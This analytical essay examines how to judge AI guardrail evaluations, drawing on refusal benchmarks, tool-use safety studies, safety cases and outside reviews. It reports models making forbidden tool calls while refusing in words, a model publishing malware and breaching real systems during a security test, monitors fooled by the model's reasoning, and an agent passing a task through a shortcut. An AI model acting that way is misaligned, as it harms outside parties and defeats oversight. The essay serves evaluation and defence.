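| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The last column applies their formula to their inputs. Their published table instead has the equivalent of 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. The formula doesn't produce these values, and they reverse the order of the two categories. The error would matter to a developer deciding which problem to fix first. Their general point still holds, since refusal rates all above 80% correspond to expected numbers that differ by a factor of about 800.

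This calculation corrects for the mix of requests but assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests of the same kind. Yu and colleagues propose treating the failure rate in a benchmark as a lower bound and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That would be sensible for a benchmark of easy, familiar prompts. But a benchmark of unusually determined attacks could have a higher failure rate than ordinary use, so treating the benchmark rate as a lower bound also needs justification.

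### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Many tests score only what a model writes, but an agent does most of its damage through tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse in text also act safely. They gave six models mock tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then used manipulative prompts to ask for data that the models shouldn't access. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained refusal language and none of the personal data they had planted.

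In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also called tools to query clinical data and export a document. The table gives figures for four of the models when their instructions encouraged them to use tools:

| Model | Runs with a forbidden call | Forbidden calls among runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 79% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% | 53% |
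| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 7% |

For GPT-5.2, a refusal was almost no evidence of safe behaviour. For the other three models, a forbidden tool call was considerably less likely when the model refused, although part of this association follows from the scoring, because a reply that leaked data from a tool couldn't count as a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira's figures suggest that how well a refusal predicts safe tool use depends on the model. They give less support to the paper's stronger conclusion that text safety doesn't transfer to tool use. Developers of newer models would have to measure the relationship again.

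Their word "simultaneously" is also too strong for these cases. They scored only the last message, after all the tool calls had finished, so a model could have looked up the data, realised what it was and then declined to pass it on. The headline figures also include the third of runs in which a guardrail was blocking forbidden calls, and a model that then reported being unable to get the data might have been counted as refusing. Blocking can't explain all of these cases, because a rougher keyword analysis that excluded the guardrail runs still found refusals or disclaimers in 432 of GPT-5.2's 900 unsafe runs.

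The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when instructed to check that each action was authorised, but in only 16% when instructed to call tools proactively. Claude's figures were 95% and 74%. A company that tests its agent with cautious instructions therefore can't assume the result holds for a customer who tells the agent to be as helpful as possible.

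Cartagena and Teixeira attribute much of Claude's advantage to its making fewer tool calls overall. Under neutral instructions, Claude called no tools in 74% of runs, and among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. But calling no tool was the right response in most of these scenarios, so leaving out the runs without calls removes most of the correct decisions. To tell good judgement from general reluctance, researchers would have to compare how often each model used its tools for permitted requests.

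They also compared runs with and without the blocking guardrail. Under neutral instructions, the guardrail reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The comparison could easily have missed an effect on attempts smaller than about 10 points. The benefit apparently came from stopping the calls, not from making the models more careful. If a customer's system gives the agent another route to the data, the guardrail may not help there.

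### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a trial than in deployment because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. It notes that metagaming isn't harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and that a model may stop expressing such reasoning in words people can read.

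In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether models faced with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

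Recognition matters because it shifts the result in one direction. Suppose a model acts harmfully at rate a when it treats a situation as a test and at rate b when it treats it as real. Let e be the share of trial runs that it treats as tests, and d the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Then

rate in the trial − rate in deployment = (e − d)·(a − b)

If a model treats half the trial runs as tests and never acts harmfully in those, but acts harmfully in 4% of the situations it takes to be real, the trial will measure a 2% rate of harmful action. The rate in deployment will be 4% if the model never mistakes real cases for tests. More trial runs tend to reduce random error, but they would not remove this difference.

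Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test would correct this only if the model mentioned the test every time it recognised one. A company can reduce e by making its test cases resemble real ones, for instance by replaying real customer emails with attacks inserted.

Comparing the two arms of a guardrail trial only partly corrects for an agent behaving differently in the trial than in real use. If the agent attempts half as many unauthorised refunds in both arms as it would in real use, the guardrail might still stop the same proportion of them, but the trial would understate how many it prevents. The proportion would also be wrong if the agent holds back the attempts most likely to get past the guardrail.

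The sign of the error depends on whether a or b is larger. A model that behaves more recklessly when it classifies its situation as a test will appear less safe in a recognisable test than it would in deployment. Such a model is also dangerous if it misclassifies deployment as a test.

### A simulation connected to the internet

During 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents the company found. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve hidden information. The prompts told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments,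 the machines were connected to the internet.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until July, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own models.

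These tests could easily have passed a check for artifact consistency. The test plan called for a simulation without internet access, and the logged prompt contained the same words. The totals could agree with the logs and every hash could match, because a false statement copied accurately into every file creates no contradiction. Attestation that covered only the model and the scoring code would have the same limitation. To find the fault, somebody had to compare the prompt with the network, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine. Anthropic lists validating the access paths and reviewing network logs and transcripts more closely among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or exposed the problem sooner.

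The transcripts contained evidence of the fault. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run one at a time, and they classified 79% as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. A check of the logs' content might therefore have found the contradiction.

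Finding the affected runs was also difficult. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. The company found the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

#### What the model wrote and what it did

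Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on those statements, and it also identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

One experiment supports the revision. Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, and edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. It stopped using the original route only when explicitly told that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

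This makes evaluation awareness harder to study. A researcher might try to estimate a and b by sorting runs according to whether the model wrote that it was in a test. But Mythos 5's actions barely followed what it wrote, so the rates in the sorted runs might not match a and b. Anthropic also had the kind of internal evidence that Seth and Sankarapu want, but it only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The company says it trusts the written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than this internal evidence, despite their flaws, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

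Simulated versions of the exercise left similar uncertainty. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In each of those runs, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true this time. The newer models are probably safer in this kind of exercise, but the simulation can't establish how often they would take such actions on real systems. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

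In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three. Single-turn tests like those Yu and colleagues counted would have missed this decline because they score only the next reply.

### Guardrails on unfamiliar cases

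Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through several of its guardrails and monitors, most of which it had not built for this kind of failure. One was the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before an agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the third, which involved an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

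The average of those three figures would have been a poor predictor of the classifier's performance on any one of them. The block rate per action also doesn't directly measure how much harm was prevented. A single block can be enough if the agent gives up, as Opus 4.7 generally did in limited reruns, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs near the beginning. However, they are triggered by offensive security work in general and would presumably have stopped a properly isolated exercise too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. Its newer monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, caught the incidents reliably. That is encouraging for similar cases but is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar ones.

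In the most instructive failure, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A trial in which the model's reasoning was honest or clumsy could have made this monitor look much better than it was. Developers can test for this weakness by running a monitor on the same actions with the reasoning present, absent and deliberately misleading.

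Three incidents from one supplier's environments are too few to estimate how well these guardrails work in general, but they are useful because nobody designed them to test the guardrails.

### Human reviewers and the work they can see

Companies often rely on people to catch what automated guardrails miss. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, argue that these reviewers can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it did, and have enough control to change its course. Builders of the agents they observed tended to give users ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, without making the agent's work understandable enough for them to know when to do so.

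One obstacle is the volume of material that reviewers have to read. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A trial that gives reviewers that much time for each case would be a poor guide to a workplace where they approve dozens of cases an hour.

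In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh found a case where a correct answer hid an error. Researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. The same shortcut would have given a wrong result with a less typical fly, so the pass was poor evidence of how the agent would perform on other data.

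A researcher in the laboratory also described an error that can arise when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, so a reviewer who checks only those two things would approve it.

These reviewers were experts who had designed the tasks and were looking for mistakes. A refund clerk has less time and may know less about how the agent works, so the clerk would probably miss more. The fieldwork explains how errors get past people but doesn't measure how many do. A company can't get that number from a short pilot either, if reviewers know somebody is checking them. Passi and Singh warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when mistakes are rare. Reviewers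 have more reason to stay alert in a trial where a fifth of the cases are bad than when only one in a thousand is.

The company could measure the clerks' catch rate more realistically by planting known bad refunds in their ordinary work, without telling them which ones, and intercepting any they approve before money moves. If the clerks handle 500 requests a day and one in 200 is planted, the company will have 100 test cases after 40 working days. The test should run long enough to show whether the clerks catch a smaller share as the work becomes routine. The company should also repeat it after adding or improving an automated guardrail, because the clerks will then see fewer attacks, and those that remain will be the ones hardest for the guardrail to detect.

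## Whether the result justifies relying on the guardrail

A company that plants bad refunds in its clerks' work learns how many the clerks catch. Before it relies on the guardrail, it also needs to know how many losses the guardrail prevents in live use (the attribution link) and whether preventing them is worth the guardrail's cost (the decision link).

### Comparing arms in live use

A guardrail's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The company can observe both outcomes for stored emails by running the guardrail over the saved refund proposals. In live use, a block changes what people do next, as when a thief rewrites the email or an honest customer gives up, so the company sees only one of the two outcomes for each email. It therefore has to compare groups of emails, and assigning the guardrail at random is the most dependable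 way to make those groups alike.

Randomising emails one at a time gives the company the most units to compare, but it gives misleading results when blocked thieves try again. Suppose 200 thieves each send one email that the agent would obey. The guardrail is applied to half of the emails and stops half of those, so 100 thieves succeed without it and 50 succeed with it. The 50 blocked thieves then send the same email again. About 25 of these emails land in the unguarded arm and succeed, and the guardrail stops the other 25 a second time. If the company counts by email, it finds 125 thefts without the guardrail and 50 with it, a fall of 60%. If it counts by the arm in which each thief started, it finds 100 and 75, a fall of 25%. Turning the guardrail on for every email would cut thefts by 50%.

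Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, call this interference and recommend choosing a unit of randomisation that contains it. A vendor could switch the guardrail on for whole client firms, so that a thief who tries the same firm again meets the guardrail again. This would make the estimate much less precise. With 40 firms and 10,000 emails from each, a correlation of just 0.01 between outcomes within a firm would reduce the 400,000 emails to the equivalent of about 4,000 independent ones, by the formula for requests written from shared templates.

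A vendor may also be reluctant to leave half its customers unprotected for the sake of a trial. A practitioner interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggested releasing the product in stages, as companies often do anyway because they can't supply everybody at once. If the vendor draws lots to decide which firms get the guardrail first, the firms still waiting become the control group, and nobody waits longer than they otherwise would have.

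### What carries over from human uplift studies

Both papers are about human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Kelly and colleagues drew up 33 guidelines for randomised trials of this kind, based on standards from medicine, psychology and other fields, but have not yet tested whether following them improves a study. Neither paper is about guardrails, but several of the problems are the same.

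AI systems can change during a study. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing many more requests. In a guardrail trial that runs both arms at once, an update to the underlying model affects both, so the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. An update to the guardrail changes only the guarded arm, so the trial measures the average effect of two guardrails. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to keep the version fixed for the whole study. A company that can't do this should at least log the version with every decision.

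The control group may also receive some of the treatment. In uplift studies, some control participants secretly use AI tools. In a guardrail trial, the "unguarded" agent may run on a model whose provider already filters requests, so the trial measures only what the new guardrail adds to that filter. That estimate is right for a customer with the same provider, but it could be far too low for one that runs an unfiltered model.

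Participants in an uplift study know whether they have the AI system, and their expectations may affect how well they do. Similarly, refund clerks who know the guardrail is on may check less carefully. If they would also know this in normal work, their carelessness is part of the guardrail's real effect, and the company should include it in the measurement. The people who score the outcomes, however, shouldn't know which arm a case came from, although they will often be able to tell from a message saying "refund blocked".

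Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to fix one primary outcome in advance, record harms in both arms with the same instruments, and analyse everyone in their assigned group. The refund company could make unauthorised refunds the primary outcome and count wrongly blocked customers as a harm. An email assigned to the guarded arm would stay in that arm even if the guardrail timed out and never checked it. Excluding such emails would measure the guardrail's performance only on the emails it checked.

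#### Two trials with people

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that tested safeguards on real users. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 interface, a version with tutoring safeguards, or neither. The ordinary version improved students' results during practice, but once the researchers took it away, those students did worse than the control group. The safeguards largely prevented this harm. Unlike a filter that blocks refunds, they were part of the tutor's design, but a guardrail trial could copy two features of the experiment.

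The researchers measured the outcome after the AI help had ended. If they had stopped at the practice results, the unsafeguarded tutor would have looked like a success, and they would have missed the harm the safeguards were meant to prevent. They also included a control group with no AI tutor. Comparing the two tutors shows that the safeguards removed most of the harm, but a school deciding whether to use the safeguarded tutor also needs to know whether students do better with it than with no AI tutor.

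A trial of this quality can take a long time. The evaluator METR published one organiser's account of a study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology over eight weeks, either with language models or with only the internet. The study cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The organiser says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. But adding a guarded model to this study, to test whether the guardrail reduces what novices can achieve, would probably have taught a developer little. Access to the models had no significant effect on whether novices completed all three core tasks, so there was no clear effect for a guardrail to reduce.

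Mukundan and colleagues also warn that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow the researchers tested. The same is true of a trial of a guardrail backed by human reviewers. If the guardrail misses 20% of attacks and the clerks, tested separately, miss 30%, 6% get past both, provided their misses are independent. If the clerks overlook everything the guardrail overlooks, 20% get past both, and the clerks add nothing. The company has to test the guardrail and the clerks together to find out how many attacks get past both.

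### How many clean trials a low rate needs

Many of the harms that people most want guardrails to prevent are rare, and a small trial may contain none at all. Suppose a tester sends n independent attacks and the guardrail stops every one. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this good would occur only 5% of the time:

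(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean attacks, the miss rate could still be 1%. Getting the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean attacks, and if the guardrail misses even one, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the tester needs about 47,000. (Srivastava's limits for his refund example were slightly higher than this rule gives because he used a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% instead of 5% above the upper end.)

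The 30,000 figure also depends on the judge detecting every miss and on the attacks having independent outcomes. If an LLM judge detects only 60% of the misses, the bound becomes 5/n, so the tester needs 50,000 attacks with no flags to reach the same bound. If the tester made 20 versions of each of 1,500 templates and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.5, then the 30,000 attacks carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound is close to 1 in 950. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If none of 110 people succeeds at something dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

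Comparing two arms takes even more data. The number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the guardrail, z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ on how likely the trial should be to detect a real difference. Suppose the guardrail halves the rate of unauthorised refunds from 1 in 10,000 emails to 1 in 20,000. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the company needs about 470,000 emails per arm. At the 0.5% threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new causal claims, it needs about 800,000, although they allow a looser threshold for large trials with a plan registered in advance. They also estimate that finding out whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as much data as finding the effect. A company that wants to know whether the guardrail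 works less well on Spanish emails may therefore need millions.

The company could get around this by sending its own attacks, which would make harm much more common in the trial. But then it would have to argue that its attacks resemble real ones. The rule of three also assumes a fixed miss rate, and attackers can change it. Once someone finds a wording that gets past the guardrail, they can reuse it and share it with others. For determined attackers, the time it takes to find such a wording may be a more useful measure.

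### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and others, bases its argument on that measure. In the paper's hypothetical case, a developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount to expected annual harm.

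The developer has experts write the harmful requests that a novice would need answered. A red team, a group hired to attack the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. Its members earn more for succeeding, and they own no shares in the company because shares might tempt them to go easy. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from an unrestricted version of the model. This gives a curve for each member that relates the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests answered.

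Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells members when they would have lost an account and adds the time a separate team needed to get a new one. Combining and extending the curves gives E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

The next step turns time into risk. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year (a), the damage from each success (D), and how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, with density f(t). They also estimate the chance of success after time t with no assistant, and use capability tests to estimate it with an unrestricted one. If a novice with the unrestricted assistant makes Q requests a day, the safeguards delay progress in this way:

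p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) later. For each situation, the yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the assistant's contribution is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for the unrestricted one. This must be a misprint, since safeguards that only cause delay could then never produce a positive contribution.)

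#### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Novices make 50 attempts a year. With the unrestricted assistant, a novice needs 200 requests at 10 a day to reach a 10% chance of success. Evading the safeguards for those 200 requests takes another 40 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chance is zero before the 200th request and 10% after it.

| Situation | Time to reach a 10% chance | Novices willing to spend it | Expected successes a year |
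|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 days | 2% | 0.1 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 20 days | 40% | 2 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 60 days | 5% | 0.25 |

The safeguards prevent 1.75 successes a year, but the assistant still adds 0.15. If each success does $100 million of damage, the assistant adds $15 million of expected damage a year. The developer compares this figure with a threshold. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a value for the threshold, but expect the developer to convert a risk level from its own safety policy into a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage. With a threshold of $20 million a year, this developer could release the assistant.

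The red team keeps working after release, because many more people are then looking for ways around the safeguards. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to make use of the jailbreak.

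#### The assumptions that matter most

In the worked example, the red team's 40 days is the only figure that comes from testing the safeguards. Experts guessed that 5% of novices would be willing to spend 60 days, and more red-teaming couldn't show whether they were right. If the true share is 10%, the assistant adds $40 million a year instead of $15 million, and the developer shouldn't release it.

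The number of attempts matters in the same way. The formulas use the same a with and without the assistant, which assumes that the assistant never encourages anybody to try. If it doubled the number of attempts, its contribution would again be $40 million. Clymer and colleagues list a fixed number of attempts among the six assumptions behind their model. They accept that some of these are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. A developer could do this by using a higher a for the safeguarded assistant, but would have to guess how much higher.

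Other parts of the case rely on the red team being more skilled than novices, on its requests covering what novices would ask, and on the AI model behaving in tests as it does in use. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for the claim about what the requests cover and for the calculation's six assumptions. The argument also depends on harm developing slowly. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make for threats that require only a few requests, and they call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

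The calculation is still a clear improvement on reporting a block rate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one way to connect safeguard tests to decisions about release, and the example shows that it does so. Anyone who thinks the 5% is too low can change it and see whether the decision changes. But the calculation has no term for legitimate users whom the safeguards block, so a developer could pass the threshold with safeguards that refuse nearly everything.

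The case also claims that the safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's own procedures and the lack of any outsider likely to remove the safeguards. Neither would help if the developer failed to notice that a safeguard was missing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report an eleven-month classifier gap that it had previously overlooked, and it revised a past rating for chemical and biological risk as a result. Continuous red-teaming might catch such a gap early, but only if the red team's requests use the unprotected route.

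### Borrowed words and missing engineering

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some critics think AI developers have adopted the name without the discipline. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that in traditional practice, a risk analysis sets the level of risk that people will tolerate, and a safety case then shows that the system meets it. It argues that AI labs blur these two steps. The safeguards case is open to this objection because the developer both sets the threshold and argues that the system meets it. A developer under commercial pressure could respond to an estimate of $40 million by setting the threshold at $50 million.

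*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a broader criticism based on system safety, a field that treats accidents as failures of organisations as well as equipment. The eleven-month gap shows why the organisation matters. A red team measures how hard the safeguards are to evade, but a company also needs someone whose job is to notice when one stops working.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who specialize in safety assurance, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases for AI mostly begin when the model is finished, and justify releasing it on the grounds that tests found no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely approves what the company had already decided to do.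 They also found a published AI safety case that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim, which Kane would call a missing inference.

The fix proposed by Feakins and colleagues starts from hazards instead of test results. The developer lists the events that could cause harm, eliminates those it can, and makes the others less likely or less severe. It then records what risk remains and who has accepted it. This record is the basis for the safety case, which covers development, release and the period afterwards. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument for two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction.

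Under this approach, the refund company would first ask whether the agent needs the power to issue refunds at all. It might let the agent approve refunds only up to $50 and send the rest to a person, which would limit each loss whatever the guardrail's miss rate. The guardrail would reduce the remaining risk, and a named manager would accept the losses it didn't prevent. The trial result, 12 unauthorised refunds out of 300, would support one claim in a much larger argument.

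This is good advice, and probably more useful to most companies than a better guardrail trial. It is only partly fair as a criticism of Clymer and colleagues, because their safety case does continue after release, although it includes little about how the developer trained the model. Following the advice also wouldn't settle the disagreement over the 5% and the 10%. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and they note that the field still lacks the industry standards that define what engineers elsewhere have to achieve. Developers might discover forgotten hazards by building a fuller safety case, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely those hazards were.

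### A Validity Case for regulators

Mukundan and colleagues propose a different kind of document. They are concerned with systems that make claims about people, such as a hiring model whose low score a manager reads as a sign of laziness. Before an institution acts on such a claim, they want it to present a Validity Case, which answers seven questions:

1. What claim will support the decision?
2. Do the observations support the meaning that the institution gives them?
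3. What could undermine the inference?
4. Why does the evidence apply here?
5. What reliance is justified?
6. Who must answer a challenge?
7. When must reliance change?

Much of this is Kane's approach in a form that a regulator could enforce. Unlike Kane, Mukundan and colleagues also specify what should happen when the argument fails. An assessor reaches one of four findings, and each has its own consequence. They wrote these for claims about people, but the findings fit a guardrail without much change:

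| Finding | Consequence | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Our customers are safer", with no definition of "safer" |
| The meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | "It stops attacks in Spanish", after a trial in English |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | English emails, with the agent from the trial |
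| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The guardrail turns out to react to the word "ignore" |

The proposal also covers developers who publish a modest claim and leave customers to infer a stronger one. A Validity Case has to cover the claims an institution conveys through its interfaces and practices as well as those in its documents. If the refund company's dashboard shows a green shield marked "protected", the company would have to justify what customers take that to mean.

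Responsibility is also divided between the provider, which supplies evidence about what the system can do, and the organisation using it, which has to show that the evidence applies to its own setting. This is reasonable for a hospital or a large employer. A small shop that buys a refund guardrail cannot realistically test it on its own customers' emails, so it would need help from the vendor or a regulator.

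Mukundan and colleagues tell assessors not to average strong evidence on one question with weak evidence on another, which is the right rule for a chain of inferences. They don't set a universal accuracy threshold, so two assessors could reach different findings from the same kit. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether assessors would be consistent or decisions would improve, and that a completed template "alone provides no assurance".

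### What an outside review established at Anthropic

Safety cases and Validity Cases both need an independent reviewer. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much such a reviewer can find out, and how much of it the public can check. The reviews concern the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage, which is very different from refund fraud. But Anthropic's risk reports have the same basic form as an evidence kit, in that both offer evidence for a conclusion about safety.

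METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. One of METR's objections was that a survey of how people at the company used its models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

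Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic's August report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. METR had much better access this time. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A verdict that only accepted or rejected the report could not have conveyed both findings.

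Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval doesn't account for that uncertainty about method, just as the chatbot company's interval didn't account for its judge's mistakes.

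METR's figure of 1.9 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's statement that its work was not yet moving twice as fast. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress before October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double.

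According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also has less reason than Anthropic to play down the acceleration.

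Two conditions of the review make that trust easier to justify. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It did so in a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures are informative because they vary from report to report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

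Full publication might not have ended the argument either. METR could check the records, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

A guardrail vendor has a similar reason for secrecy, because publishing its test attacks would help thieves practise. Its customers could ask for a review on METR's terms. An outside reviewer would see the attacks, the agent's responses and the judge's verdicts, and could say publicly whether any of the reviewer's conclusions depend on something the vendor won't release.
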